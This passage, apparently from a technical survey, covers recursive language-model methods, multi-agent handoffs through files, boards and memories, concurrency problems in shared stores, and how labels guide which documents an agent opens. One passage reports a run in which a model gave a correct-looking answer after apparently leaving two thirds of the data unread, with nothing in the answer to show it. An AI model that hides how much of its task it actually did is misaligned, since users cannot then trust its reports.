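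The other set-up has the variable but no sub-calls. Without them, GPT-5 kept most of its score on CodeQA (58.0 against 62.0) and BrowseComp-Plus (88.0 against 91.3), where a keyword search can find the few files or documents that matter. On OOLONG it dropped to 36.0, lower than its score from reading the whole prompt. The model had to use keyword rules to judge whether a line was asking for a person or a place, and such rules can miss cases, just as the search for "B-4471" would miss an engineer who wrote "lot 4471".

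Qwen3-Coder did better without sub-calls on two tasks. On BrowseComp-Plus it scored 46.0 without them and 44.7 with them, a difference of two questions out of 150, which is too small to mean much. On CodeQA it scored 66.0 without them and 56.0 with them, and the runs without them cost a fifth as much. Zhang and colleagues had already added a warning to Qwen3-Coder's prompt because without it the model started thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks. Sub-calls did help Qwen3-Coder by about 5 points each on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, where a model has to read most of the lines.

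*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) goes further and claims that recursion is not the main source of the method's performance. Its version drops the sub-calls, has the model write several programs for exploring the text, and picks one using three signals: whether the programs agree, how long the reasoning was, and the model's stated confidence. This matched or beat the full method. The paper also found that the full method is weaker on tasks that depend heavily on meaning, where rough rules in code are not enough. In the main table, however, sub-calls helped most on such tasks. Both results can be true if root models tend to write keyword rules even when they could ask another model to read. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the models never divided the text in any way more complicated than equal chunks or keyword searches.

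Advice about dividing up a problem did not replace the session either. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 an adapted version of their method's hints but no session, and its solve rate fell from 38.7% to 28.6%. The rate rose from 26% to 37% on mathematics but fell from 53.6% to 19.1% on logic. The original hints tell the root model to keep every checked answer in a variable and to treat any value that isn't there as nonexistent. A model without a session has to keep those values in its context.

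### How strong the comparison with summaries is

The summary set-up reads through the input and compacts its context each time the window fills. With GPT-5, it scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, against 91.3 for the full method. But to save money, Zhang and colleagues had the much cheaper GPT-5-nano write the summaries and used GPT-5 only for the final answer, so the gap of about 21 points may overstate the loss from summarizing.

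In a check on 20 of the questions, scores with GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano as summarisers were comparable. But a 10-point difference would be only two answers, so the check could easily have missed a difference that size.

Qwen3-Coder wrote its own summaries, so the comparison is cleaner. On BrowseComp-Plus it scored 38.0 with summaries and 44.7 with the full method, or about 57 correct answers versus 67. The difference in cost was much larger, at $8.98 per question with summaries and $0.84 with the full method, because the model had to read all 6 to 11 million tokens to summarize them.

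On OOLONG, the summary set-up and GPT-5 alone had nearly the same score and cost, probably because the whole input fits in the window and there was little to summarise. The gap is widest on OOLONG-Pairs, 0.1 against 58.0, but the input there is only 32,000 tokens. The summary set-up failed for the same reason as GPT-5 alone, so its score doesn't measure how much information a summary would have lost.

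### Costs vary more than the averages suggest

Zhang and colleagues describe their method's costs as comparable to those of a single call to the model. That is roughly right for GPT-5, where the full method cost slightly less than the model alone on CodeQA, about twice as much on OOLONG-Pairs and about three times as much on OOLONG. It is wrong for Qwen3-Coder, where the method cost 7 times as much on CodeQA, 10 times as much on OOLONG and 20 times as much on OOLONG-Pairs.

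The costs also have a long tail. On OOLONG, the full method with GPT-5 had a mean cost of $0.43 and a standard deviation of $0.85. Costs cannot go below zero, so a standard deviation twice the mean implies that most runs were cheap and a few were very expensive. Over the three tasks that the base model can run, the median run with the method was cheaper than the median call to GPT-5, but the most expensive runs cost far more than any single call. The cost of summarization was much more predictable. On BrowseComp-Plus, it had a mean of $0.57 and a standard deviation of $0.10, compared with a mean of $0.99 and a standard deviation of $1.22 for the full method.

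Running times are distributed the same way, with rare extreme cases. The system waited for each model call to finish before starting the next, so a loop with hundreds of calls took a long time. Zhang and colleagues expect that running calls in parallel would largely fix this, and that a time limit could stop the extreme cases.

Cost follows input length only loosely. In one run from the paper, GPT-5 had 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens and had to name the winner of a beauty pageant at a festival named after a vegetable stew. It searched for keywords from the question and for place names and dishes that it guessed from general knowledge. One document matched. GPT-5 had a sub-call read it, used two more to check the answer, and got it right for $0.079.

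In the second run, Qwen3-Coder had an OOLONG-Pairs question with only 32,000 tokens of input. It sent the lines to sub-calls in batches of 100 to be classified, collected the 131 users who qualified, and built the full list of pairs in a variable. That list was the answer, assuming the sub-calls had classified the lines correctly. But the model's attempt to return the variable failed, and it repeated the classification five times with slight changes. When the system finally prompted it for an answer, it typed one out instead of returning the list. That answer was wrong, and the run cost $1.12.

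A third run gave the correct answer, but the model may have left two thirds of the data unread, and a user could not tell this from the answer. The model had to determine whether one kind of answer was more common than another among 3,182 lines, and it was instructed not to estimate. The code that the paper reproduces for the main step covers at most the first 1,000 lines.

### Training a small model for the job

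Many of these mistakes happen because the models weren't trained for this set-up. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on recorded runs of unrelated tasks by Qwen3-Coder, a model about 60 times larger. They started with 2,250 runs and removed those that scored zero or ended after one turn, leaving 1,072. In the data they cleaned, 16% of turns misused the final-answer command and 13% tried to return a variable in the wrong way. They corrected these errors automatically before training.

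Training took the equivalent of 48 hours on one high-end graphics processor. It raised the small model's scores from 26.0 to 32.0 on CodeQA, from 2.0 to 14.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, from 24.0 to 32.0 on OOLONG and from 4.3 to 5.2 on OOLONG-Pairs. The model's costs fell or stayed the same on most tasks because it made fewer mistakes in the session. These results suggest that directing the work is a separate skill from reading. The trained model still did far worse than Qwen3-Coder on most tasks.

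### Reproductions with other models

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) ran the published code with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Wang tested them on two of the benchmarks, OOLONG and the search for one sentence in unrelated text, with 20 questions per condition and one run each.

On the search task, both models answered every question correctly on their own. With the variable and sub-calls, DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 85% and Kimi's to 90%, and DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the method does not help on short or simple inputs, though they saw no loss of accuracy on this task with GPT-5.

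On OOLONG, the method lowered Kimi's score from 86.6 to 60.0 and raised DeepSeek's from 0.0 to 42.1. Wang treats DeepSeek's increase as confirmation of the original result. But according to Wang's notes, DeepSeek had found the answers without the method and scored zero because it gave them in long explanations instead of the required format. The increase therefore shows that the method helped DeepSeek follow the format, not that DeepSeek had trouble with long inputs.

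Kimi's result is a more serious challenge, but Wang's inputs were at most 65,536 tokens, half the length of those in the original test, so the base model had an easier task. The scores may also be on different scales. Wang writes the scoring rule as max(0, 1 − 0.75*d*), which gives 0.25 to a count that is off by one, while Zhang and colleagues' rule gives it 0.75.

Patel, an independent researcher, reaches a more favourable conclusion in *Recursive Language Models on Commodity Hardware* (2026), a self-published working paper. Patel claims to replicate results on three of the benchmarks with a 2-billion-parameter model on a laptop. This seems at odds with Zhang and colleagues' experience that models as small as 8 billion parameters struggle because they don't write code well enough.

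### Letting the helpers have helpers

In the original set-up, the root model's helpers cannot start their own helpers, which the paper calls a recursion depth of one. The paper suggests deeper recursion as future work, and its prompt for this gives the root model a second function that starts a helper with its own session.

Wang also tested a depth of two and found it no better in any condition. DeepSeek fell from 85% to 70% on the search task and from 42.1 to 33.7 on OOLONG. Kimi stayed at 90% on the search task and fell from 60.0 to 55.0 on OOLONG. DeepSeek's average time on the search task rose again, to 344.5 seconds, although it used slightly fewer tokens than at a depth of one. Wang attributes that to runs that ended early with formatting errors or kept repeating small calls.

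In one transcript, DeepSeek was asked for the "magic numbers" hidden in a text and replied with the numbers physicists use to describe stable atomic nuclei. The printed question asks about magic numbers "for unknown", which looks like a template with a missing word, so the set-up may be partly responsible. In another run, DeepSeek spent over 12 minutes checking answers it already had. The search task has 20 questions per condition, so one answer changes the score by 5 points, and the smaller differences are weak evidence. The increase in time is too large to be chance.

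Theory points in the opposite direction. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) compares which problems a model could solve in principle with different depths of recursion. If the depth stays constant as the input grows, recursion can solve nothing that a single model could not solve by managing its own context well, for example with summaries. Recursion adds power only when the depth can grow with the problem.

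This doesn't contradict the results on BrowseComp-Plus, because the theorem covers only inputs that fit in the context. It also assumes a model that never makes mistakes, whereas Wang's models made more mistakes with each added level.

### Coding agents with the input in a file

A file name is also a pointer, and coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex already search files without loading them in full. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs, all using GPT-5, on 199 OOLONG questions with inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. In results it takes from an earlier paper by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 59.22 with the full text in its window, 64.38 with the method of Zhang and colleagues, and 71.75 in Codex with the input in files.

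A standard coding agent, which mostly sorted the entries by matching text patterns, did better than a system designed to have models read them. The range of input lengths may partly explain this. Five of the thirteen length groups have inputs of 16,000 tokens or fewer, where Zhang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for their method. They also tested on only one of OOLONG's datasets, where keyword rules work badly.

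In Lumer and colleagues' own design, the main agent writes a script that starts many subagents, each with its own files and tools, and collects their results from a shared file. This combines a pointer to the input with a reader for every entry or group of entries. The design scored 81.36, and 89.77 with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Lumer and colleagues attribute the gain to the helpers' tools, since the model was the same as in the baselines. They argue that the earlier method cannot open files or run code. That is true of its helpers, but its root model runs code on every turn. The comparison also relies on another team's runs. Lumer and colleagues did not record exact token counts or running times, though they expect the largest cost to come from subagents rereading the same shared text. Their data therefore cannot show whether the 17-point advantage over the earlier method is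 worth the money.

Plain code agents with the documents in a variable have become a standard baseline. *Realize What Matters* (2026) compares against both such an agent and the method of Zhang and colleagues, using the newer Qwen3.5 models. On one of its benchmarks, the code agent often needed more than the default limit of 20 steps, so the researchers raised the limit to 60. The paper notes that neither baseline builds anything reusable from the documents. A second question about the forty reports would therefore start from the raw text again, and if it also depended on every report, the models would have to reread all forty.

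## Handing work between subagents through files and shared stores

A subagent is a language-model worker that another model starts with a fresh context. When it finishes, its context is lost and only its reply remains. Many systems therefore have subagents write their findings to a persistent file or shared store and pass on only the location.

### One exchange, step by step

A lead agent plans the work, starts the subagents, and assigns each one a piece. A subagent writes its full result to a file in a shared store, then replies with the file's path and a short note. The lead can read the file, leave it unread, or give the path to another subagent.

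In the recall example, the forty reports are files in one folder, and the lead starts four subagents. Each gets the 2,000 tokens of instructions, ten report paths, and the name of a file to write to. The first subagent reads 12,000 tokens and writes one line per report, with the station, the seal, the batch number exactly as the engineer wrote it, and the report's path. At 60 tokens a line, its file is 600 tokens long. Its reply to the lead takes about 30 tokens and gives the file's path and the number of matches.

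Once all four subagents have replied, the lead has read 120 tokens. The replies include the number of stations that matched, three, but don't identify them. If the next step is to write work orders, the lead doesn't need those details, because it can start a fifth subagent and give it the folder of findings. That subagent reads 2,400 tokens, finds "lot 4471" instead of "B-4471" on one line, and opens that station's report to check.

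Splitting the first reading among four subagents takes more tokens, 48,000 against 42,000 for a single reader, because each subagent reads the instructions. The files save tokens later, because whatever the lead reads stays in its context on every later turn. Without a file, the lead would also have to write the findings out again to pass them on, and could miscopy 4471 as 4417. If the manufacturer recalls a different batch next month, a worker can find the affected stations from the 2,400 tokens of findings, since they list every station's batch and not only the matches.

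Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans a search, starts three to five subagents in parallel and combines what they return. The lead saves its plan to memory at the start, because the system cuts off its context beyond 200,000 tokens. In an appendix, Anthropic advises that subagents store some results directly in an external system and pass a reference back to the lead, because retelling a result at each stage loses information and copying large outputs through the conversation uses up tokens. It considers this method best for structured outputs such as code, reports and charts.

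Anthropic published no measurement of how well this advice works. Its figures cover the whole system, which beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. Multi-agent systems in its data also used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the gain probably came from using more tokens.

Instructions can lose details when a lead agent passes them to subagents, just as results can when subagents report back. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a lead agent that knew the exact format of a program's input, including a field called file_data. Its subagents saw only what it wrote in each message, and in one case the message left out the field's name. The subagent guessed three other names, so the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review. This could not have happened the same way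 in a standard coding agent, because the agent that writes the code also reads the file that specifies the format. A lead can get the same protection by sending its subagents the path of that file instead of a description.

In some systems, the lead does not read the material it passes on. In *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a group of agents for mathematical research, one subagent receives a file with the problem, breaks the problem into lemmas and submits a report file. The lead passes these files between subagents unread, much as a worker in Christiano's scheme forwards a pointer without opening it.

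Other systems create the pointers automatically. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that saves any long tool output to a scratch file and leaves a 500-character preview and the path in the conversation. The system also adds a hint to have a subagent process the file or, if the agent has no tool for starting subagents, to search the file in parts.

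### Files, boards, memories and live objects

The main alternatives to files as shared stores differ in who can use them, how long they last and how a worker refers to an item.

| Store | Who can read and write | How long data lasts | How workers name an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain files | Any agent with access to the folder, with read-only access as an option | Until someone deletes them | By path |
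| Shared board | Every agent on the task | Usually until the task ends | By author or order of posting |
| Persistent memory | Agents with permission, in this session or a later one | Until someone removes or replaces them | By key or by search |
| Live program objects | Code running in the same program | One method call for local variables, longer for an agent's own fields | By variable name |

Access to files is the easiest to restrict. In Lumer and Paul's coding system, the parent chooses one of three types of subagent: one with full file access, one that can only read files, and one that runs commands. Four readers and one writer would be enough for the recall question.

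Agents can post messages to a shared board, often called a blackboard, instead of sending each one to a single recipient. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), agents communicate only through the board and have no private memories. One agent looks for contradictions among the posts, and the system cleans the board to save tokens. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a research system with up to 16 subagents, the lead can create tasks and read and post on the board, but it has no search tool, so it depends on what the subagents report.

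If every agent reads every post, a board amounts to copying. If forty workers each post a 60-token finding and all of them read the whole board, they read 96,000 tokens in total, whereas a lead reading it alone would read 2,400. A board can avoid this by holding paths and short labels instead of full results, or by admitting fewer posts. *Learning to Share* (2026) tested the second option with teams working in parallel on the same problem. Shared memory cut the mean completion time by 8.4 minutes compared with teams that shared nothing. A small trained filter that chose which steps to store gave the best accuracy on both benchmarks, ahead of storing everything and of having a full language model choose.

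The same question arises with memory that persists across sessions. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) compared three conditions on 24 recurring tasks, such as refreshing a report with new data. Without memory, the model read an average of 2,100 tokens and wrote 8,200. With the full history of earlier sessions, it read 18,700 and wrote 9,600, but completed fewer tasks than without memory. With a selection from that history, it read 3,400, wrote 4,100 and completed the most tasks. The researchers wrote the tasks themselves, based on requests from users of their own system, so the selection may suit these tasks unusually well.

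### Live objects passed by name

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents Native Python Object-Oriented Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) extends pointers to any value in a running program. In this framework, an agent is a Python object whose fields hold its data and whose methods are its actions. When a programmer writes only three dots as the body of a method, a language model carries out the method by writing and running code.

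Such a method receives its arguments as live objects. The model sees each variable's name and a fixed-size preview with its type, true length, and a short sample from the beginning and end. A list of one hundred integers, for example, takes one line, which shows ten of them. As in the recursive method of Zhang and colleagues, the full data stays in the variable, where the model's code can work on it.

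In the recall example, the model could define a function that has another model read one report and return the seal and batch number in fixed fields. It could then run it on all forty reports at once:

```python
findings = await asyncio.gather(*[read_report(r) for r in reports])
matches = [f for f in findings if f.batch == "4471"]
print(len(matches))
```

Only the number 3 enters the lead's context, and the forty findings stay in memory as typed values. In the recursive method, helpers receive pieces of text by default, whereas a helper in this framework can receive an object and explore it with code. Some helper must still read the text itself eventually. If that helper is a single model call, the framework puts the whole report into its prompt, up to a size limit, because the call has no second turn in which to look inside a variable.

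Local variables disappear when the method that created them returns, while values stored on the agent can last longer. A subagent in another program can't read either, but it can read a file. The framework therefore has an optional long-term memory, kept in a single database file that several agents can share.

Current models can use the interface. Furgale and colleagues ran 88 short tests five times each on ten models, and 97.9% of the runs passed. The hardest group of tests required carefully tracking items in a large batch, which the recall question also requires. On one of these batch tests, small models passed 8 of 20 runs and large models passed 23 of 30.

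The evidence on token use is less direct. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the framework with GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting solved 82.2% using about 1.1 million tokens per task. A minimal coding agent called PI solved 78.2% with 2.2 million. Furgale and colleagues attribute the lower token use to keeping tool outputs as live values instead of repeating them in the conversation, but the systems also differ in other ways. For example, the framework doesn't let a task finish until the model supplies evidence and a command to verify the result. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, with the same model and setting, PI did slightly better (75.3% to 73.0%).

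A cleaner test of the long-term memory had two groups of agents play the same 25 puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3 with the same model and instructions. The group with the memory system scored 50.2%, and the group with plain note files scored 38.4%. The memory system also puts related notes into the agent's context without waiting for a request, so part of the advantage may come from reminding the agent that a note exists. Each game had only one agent, so the test covers an agent's handover to itself over time and provides little evidence about handovers between agents. Each condition was also run only once.

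### The case for sharing everything

The day before Anthropic's account came out, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published an argument against splitting work at all. Yan (2025) gave two principles in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. First, agents should share their full traces (records of everything they read, did and wrote), not only individual messages. Second, every action carries unstated decisions, and conflicting decisions produce bad results. He advised ruling out by default any design that breaks either principle.

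Yan's example is a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One subagent builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a third agent has to combine them. Yan argued that copying the original task to both subagents would not be enough, because in a real product the task has usually emerged from a long conversation in which any detail might matter. He preferred a single agent working in one continuous context and, for very long tasks, a separate model that compresses the history, though he admitted that this compression is hard to get right.

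A pointer meets the first principle using less context than a copy does. The lead can save the whole conversation to a file and give both subagents the path, and each can look up what the user said about the style of the game. A pointer doesn't help with the second principle, because while the two subagents work at the same time, the bird's style isn't yet in any file that the subagent drawing the background could open. Either somebody has to choose the style and write it down first, or the subagents have to work one after the other.

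The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic also wrote that multiple agents were a poor fit for tasks in which all agents need the same context, including most coding. Yan approved of how Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, used subagents in 2025. They answered questions and wrote no code, so what they read stayed out of the main agent's context. Both companies accepted subagents that read, but their evidence came from different work, research for Anthropic and software for Cognition.

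Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reported that a narrower class of systems now worked, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes. Cognition's reviewing agent, which checks the code Devin writes, worked best when it saw only the changes and shared no context with Devin beforehand. It found an average of two bugs per set of changes, about 58% of them severe. But when a cheaper model consults a stronger one on a difficult point, Yan recommends sharing the full context, because the cheaper model is bad at choosing what the stronger one needs to know. He also noted that Anthropic had launched a similar trial feature that lets its smaller models consult larger ones.

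These are a company's reports on its own products, and they give no figures comparing the two ways of reviewing. Still, Yan's reason for the clean context is plausible: a reviewer that hasn't read the author's reasoning can question it. Cognition also has a manager agent that divides large tasks among other agents. Yan reports that agents in this setup wrongly assumed they shared state with the agents they started. An agent that sends a path under this assumption may be pointing to a file that the receiver cannot open.

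Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, decide whether to split a task by drawing it as a graph of steps and dependencies. They look for bridges, single links whose removal would split the graph into separate parts. Subagents tended to help where only a few such links connected the parts, and a single agent often did better where the steps were tightly coupled. Adding more agents or deeper levels of subagents did not reliably help. In the recall example, each report depends on one link, the question about the batch, while the bird and the background are tightly coupled because they share gravity, scale and style.

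### Experiments on the handoff

Each experiment here covers part of the comparison between passing a pointer, a summary and a full transcript, mostly by having one model take over another's unfinished work. None compares all three on the same tasks between a lead agent and its subagents.

The closest experiment is in *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). One model started a task, and another took over permanently 30% or 75% of the way through the first model's usual run. The second model always got the files as the first had left them. In one version, its context also included the first model's whole history. In the other, it got the path to a log file with one record per turn, a description of the file's format, and advice to look at the last records first. The weaker model was Qwen3.8-27B, and the three stronger ones were GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the percentage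 of tasks solved on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks, with the mean cost per task in US dollars in brackets.

| Who starts → who finishes | History in context, 30% | History in context, 75% | Log file, 30% | Log file, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → GLM | 51.3 (4.04) | 38.9 (2.61) | 62.8 (2.93) | 53.1 (1.87) |
| Qwen → Kimi | 47.8 (7.77) | 37.2 (5.76) | 62.0 (4.45) | 50.4 (2.52) |
| Qwen → GPT | 73.5 (6.20) | 58.4 (8.84) | 70.8 (5.00) | 67.3 (5.74) |
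| GLM → Qwen | 61.1 | 62.8 | 54.9 | 59.3 |
| Kimi → Qwen | 69.9 | 76.1 | 56.6 | 76.1 |
| GPT → Qwen | 54.9 | 66.4 | 56.6 | 67.3 |

The lower three rows leave out costs because the researchers counted Qwen's tokens as free, which makes the two versions cost the same.

When the weaker model went first, the log file gave higher accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons and a lower cost in 11, counting a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1. When the stronger model went first, the full history did better in 8 of 12 and the log file in 3. Some of these differences are tiny (66.4 against 67.3 is one task), but the gaps of 10 points or more are unlikely to be chance. A weak model's history contains wrong turns, most of which a receiver can skip if it has a log file. A strong model's history is worth reading in full, and a receiver that has to choose what to open may miss something useful. Li and colleagues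 suspect that GPT-5.6 Sol is a partial exception because its full reasoning isn't revealed, so a receiver loses less by not reading its whole history.

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) found the same reversal but had no pointer condition. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol, on SWE-bench Verified. The receiver again kept the edited files and got the full history, a summary of it, or nothing else. When Opus took over from Haiku, it solved 69.2% of tasks with the full history at $1.61 per task, 71.8% with Haiku's summary at $0.75, and 72.4% with only the files at $0.81. Opus working alone from the start solved 79.2% at $0.72, so every handover solved fewer tasks and cost more. When Sol took over from Luna, it solved 79.7% with only the files and 67.5% with the full history.

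Dropping the history lowered solve rates when a weaker model took over from a stronger one. Haiku solved 60.9% of tasks with only Opus's files and 65.6% with Opus's history as well, while Luna solved 75.4% with only Sol's files and 81.0% with Sol's history as well. A subagent that returns finished files without an account of how it reached them may therefore leave out information that a weaker successor needs. Including a path to a log would keep that account available, but this study did not test that.

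On a different kind of task, prose summaries did worst. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) uses 739 synthetic tasks in which a model continues earlier work and must respect what was already decided or done. With handoffs of equal length, GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 42.8% of tasks when given a prose summary, 44.7% when given the most recent part of the transcript, and 52.1% when given a structured list of facts, commitments, actions and remaining work. With the full history, it did so in 57.9%. Some summaries had been cut short to fit the length limit, but on the 429 tasks where this didn't happen, the structured list still led by about 3 points on the share of requirements met.

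Even so, 57.9% is well below the 85.3% success rate GPT-5.4 reached when the researchers told it outright what state the task should be in. A pointer to the full history can give a receiver only what that history contains, so much of the difficulty would remain.

If workers have to pass on summaries, what they summarise affects how much is lost. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied chains of handovers in which each agent passes on rules it has worked out. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and that loss disappeared when each agent wrote its summary from the stored record. A store that keeps the original record makes this possible, even if most workers never open it.

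*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) isolates the choice between pasting and pointing, though for a tool's output rather than another agent's. It gave agents a chemistry simulator whose long report arrived either in the conversation or as a file with a table of contents. The agents computed the correct value about as often in both versions but answered with it less often when they had to open the file. In one case, the simulation wrote the answer to its report (a pH of 2.751) and, with more digits, to a second file that the agent had defined. The agent's answer depended on which copy it read. Once an instruction named the report as authoritative, agents stopped skipping it, and GPT-5.2 recovered the accuracy it had with the pasted version. Storing the same result in two files is therefore a risk even if neither file changes.

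Other comparisons favour shared stores, but they change more than the handoff, so their results can't be attributed to it alone. In *FS-Researcher* (2026), one agent collects material in a shared folder and another writes the report from it. Merging the two agents lowered the report's score from 52.76 to 42.41, but this tests the division of labour rather than the handoff. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025) found that, on average over its datasets, a shared board beat a design in which a lead agent assigns the work. However, helpers using the board also chose which requests to take. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) includes both summaries and exact records in shared memory, but each of its 36 scenarios uses only one kind of handoff, so the effect of the handoff can't be separated from differences between scenarios.

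### Stale reads and conflicting writes

Any store that several agents can change can also cause stale reads, in which a worker relies on data that has changed since it looked. In the recall example, a subagent records that station 17 fitted batch 4471, and an hour later the engineer corrects the report to 4417. The findings file still has the old number, and nothing in it shows that the source has changed.

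The second is a conflicting write. Suppose the subagents share one file of matches, which so far lists station 3. Two of them open it at about the same time. One adds station 17 and saves "3, 17". The other, which still has the earlier version in its context, adds station 29 and saves "3, 29". Both read their reports correctly, but station 17 has disappeared from the list.

One remedy is version numbers. The store gives the file a new number each time someone saves it, and a worker must state the number it read when it saves. In the example, both subagents read version 1. The first save creates version 2, so the store rejects the second, and that subagent has to read the file again and save "3, 17, 29". Databases have long used this method. Each rejected save requires an extra read and write, and rejections become frequent when many workers edit the same file. Version numbers also reveal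 stale reads, because a finding based on version 1 of report 17 may be out of date once the store holds version 2.

Another remedy is to use each name only once. Every subagent writes its own new file and saves any correction under a new name, so nobody can overwrite anyone else's work. Christiano made messages immutable for the same reason. The drawback is that some worker has to merge the files and know which is the latest. *Librarian Agents* (2026) applies the rule only to originals. Its agents can create, merge and delete notes and summaries but never the raw documents. Each derived file links to its sources, so a worker who finds a gap in a summary can check them.

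The third is to have a single writer, as Yan now recommends. Subagents send proposals or write to private files, and one agent makes all changes to the shared version. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that turns mathematics into machine-checked proofs and only partly follows this approach. Its subagents get read-only background notes, and the lead copies most results back into the project, but some subagents edit the project's files directly. A single writer can delay the other agents. Anthropic's lead agent waits for each group of subagents to finish, so one slow search can block the whole system. Anthropic expected that letting subagents run independently would be faster but would make it harder to keep their shared data consistent.

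A pointer into a changing store can also refer either to what the sender saw or to whatever is there now. In the long-term memory system of Furgale and colleagues, some entries refer to live data, which the system looks up when an agent recalls the entry, so the agent does not answer from an old copy. An engineer about to replace a seal wants the current data, but somebody investigating why the first list was wrong needs the version that the subagent read.

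None of these methods makes an agent check the store again. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested pairs of agents whose tasks depended on each other. GPT-6 Astra's pairs succeeded in 49 of 50 cases with a shared store and in none with private stores and the same interface. The result depended on one clause in the prompt. Without it, in one of the study's two implementations, 71 of 100 agents had a partner that never wrote anything. The other 29 had a partner that wrote, but 16 of them had already submitted their answer by then, and 13 were still working and never checked the store again. Claude Sonnet 5 almost never succeeded even with the shared store, mainly because its agents seldom wrote to it.

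An agent can also repeat a change that the record shows as complete. In the synthetic tasks of Li, Maeda and colleagues, two of 114 continuations from a structured list updated a customer's address a second time, although the list showed the update as done. The repeated update did no harm in a simulator, but ordering a replacement seal twice would cost money.

Changes to shared work can also make a subagent's whole context stale. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a system in which a lead keeps a partly finished proof and sends out subagents to try variations on it. Each new subagent starts from scratch and spends so many of its five turns searching the library that it submits only about one attempt. Reusing old subagents would avoid repeating those searches, but once the lead accepts a new version of the proof, their context still describes the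 old one.

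## Describing what lies behind a pointer

A worker with forty unopened reports has to decide which to open from their labels alone. If a label makes a report look irrelevant, the worker will leave it unopened, and the batch number inside it will be missing from the answer.

### Six labels for the same three reports

Three of the forty reports serve as examples. At station 8, the engineer replaced a noisy bearing and left the seals alone. At station 17, the engineer replaced a leaking seal with one from batch B-4471. During the annual service at station 29, the engineer replaced a worn seal and wrote "lot 4471" in the parts list. A worker looking for the recalled batch should open reports 17 and 29 and can skip 8. The table lists six kinds of label and roughly how many tokens forty labels of each kind take up.

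| Label | Report 8 | Report 17 | Report 29 | Tokens for forty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare number | #8 | #17 | #29 | 120 |
| Type and size | Report, 940 tokens | Report, 1,020 tokens | Report, 1,100 tokens | 280 |
| Title | Station 8: bearing noise | Station 17: leaking seal | Station 29: annual service | 400 |
| One-line description | Replaced bearing, noise gone | Replaced leaking seal, pressure test passed | Annual service, changed oil, filter and seal | 600 |
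| Outline with pointers | Work done #8.1, parts used #8.2, readings #8.3 | Work done #17.1, parts used #17.2, readings #17.3 | Work done #29.1, parts used #29.2, readings #29.3 | 1,000 |
| Summary with a pointer to the source | Bearing noisy since spring. Engineer replaced it, checked both seals and left them in place. Pump back in service. | Seal leaking at the drive end. Engineer fitted a new one, which passed the pressure test. Pump back in service. | Annual service. Engineer changed the oil, the filter and a worn seal. All readings normal. | 1,400 |

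A worker given only the numbers of forty reports knows how many there are but has no reason to prefer report 17 to report 8. Numbers are enough for someone who only forwards the reports, because the next worker learns what they are from the question that comes with them.

She can see from the sizes that opening everything would take 40,000 tokens and that she should split the reading among helpers, but she still can't choose between reports. Files usually also have a date, which sometimes lets her rule reports out. If the manufacturer first shipped the batch in March, she can skip every report from January and February. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists sizes, names, folders and timestamps among the clues an agent can use before it opens anything. For example, a file named test_utils.py probably has a different purpose in a folder of tests than in a folder of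 core program code.

Going by titles, she correctly opens 17 and skips 8, but wrongly skips 29. Engineers title reports after the reason for the visit, and the seal at station 29 was incidental. The one-line descriptions correct this. If twelve of the forty mention a seal, she opens twelve reports instead of forty. But she can safely skip the other 28 only if the descriptions list every part, since a description that omits a seal looks the same as one for a visit without a seal.

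All three reports have the same headings, so the outline doesn't help her choose between them, but it does show where a batch number would be. If each parts list is 100 tokens long, reading all forty takes 4,000 tokens. The summary of report 8 is the only label that rules out a new seal. The other two summaries are riskier because they read like complete accounts of the visit, and a worker may answer from them without noticing that neither gives a batch.

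A bad label can cause two errors, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) define in *From Docs to Descriptions* for tools that a language model picks by description. The model may pick no tool when the right one is available, or it may pick the wrong one. With stored text, opening the wrong report wastes 1,000 tokens, while leaving the right one closed drops a station from the recall list.

### Names first, then instructions, then files

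A worker can see a short label for everything and a longer one for whatever looks promising. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* calls this progressive disclosure. A skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and other files for one kind of task, such as working with PDF documents. When the agent starts, it sees only the name and description of each installed skill. If a skill looks relevant, the agent reads its main file. That file refers to others, which the agent reads only if it needs them, so an agent extracting text from a PDF never opens the instructions for filling in forms.

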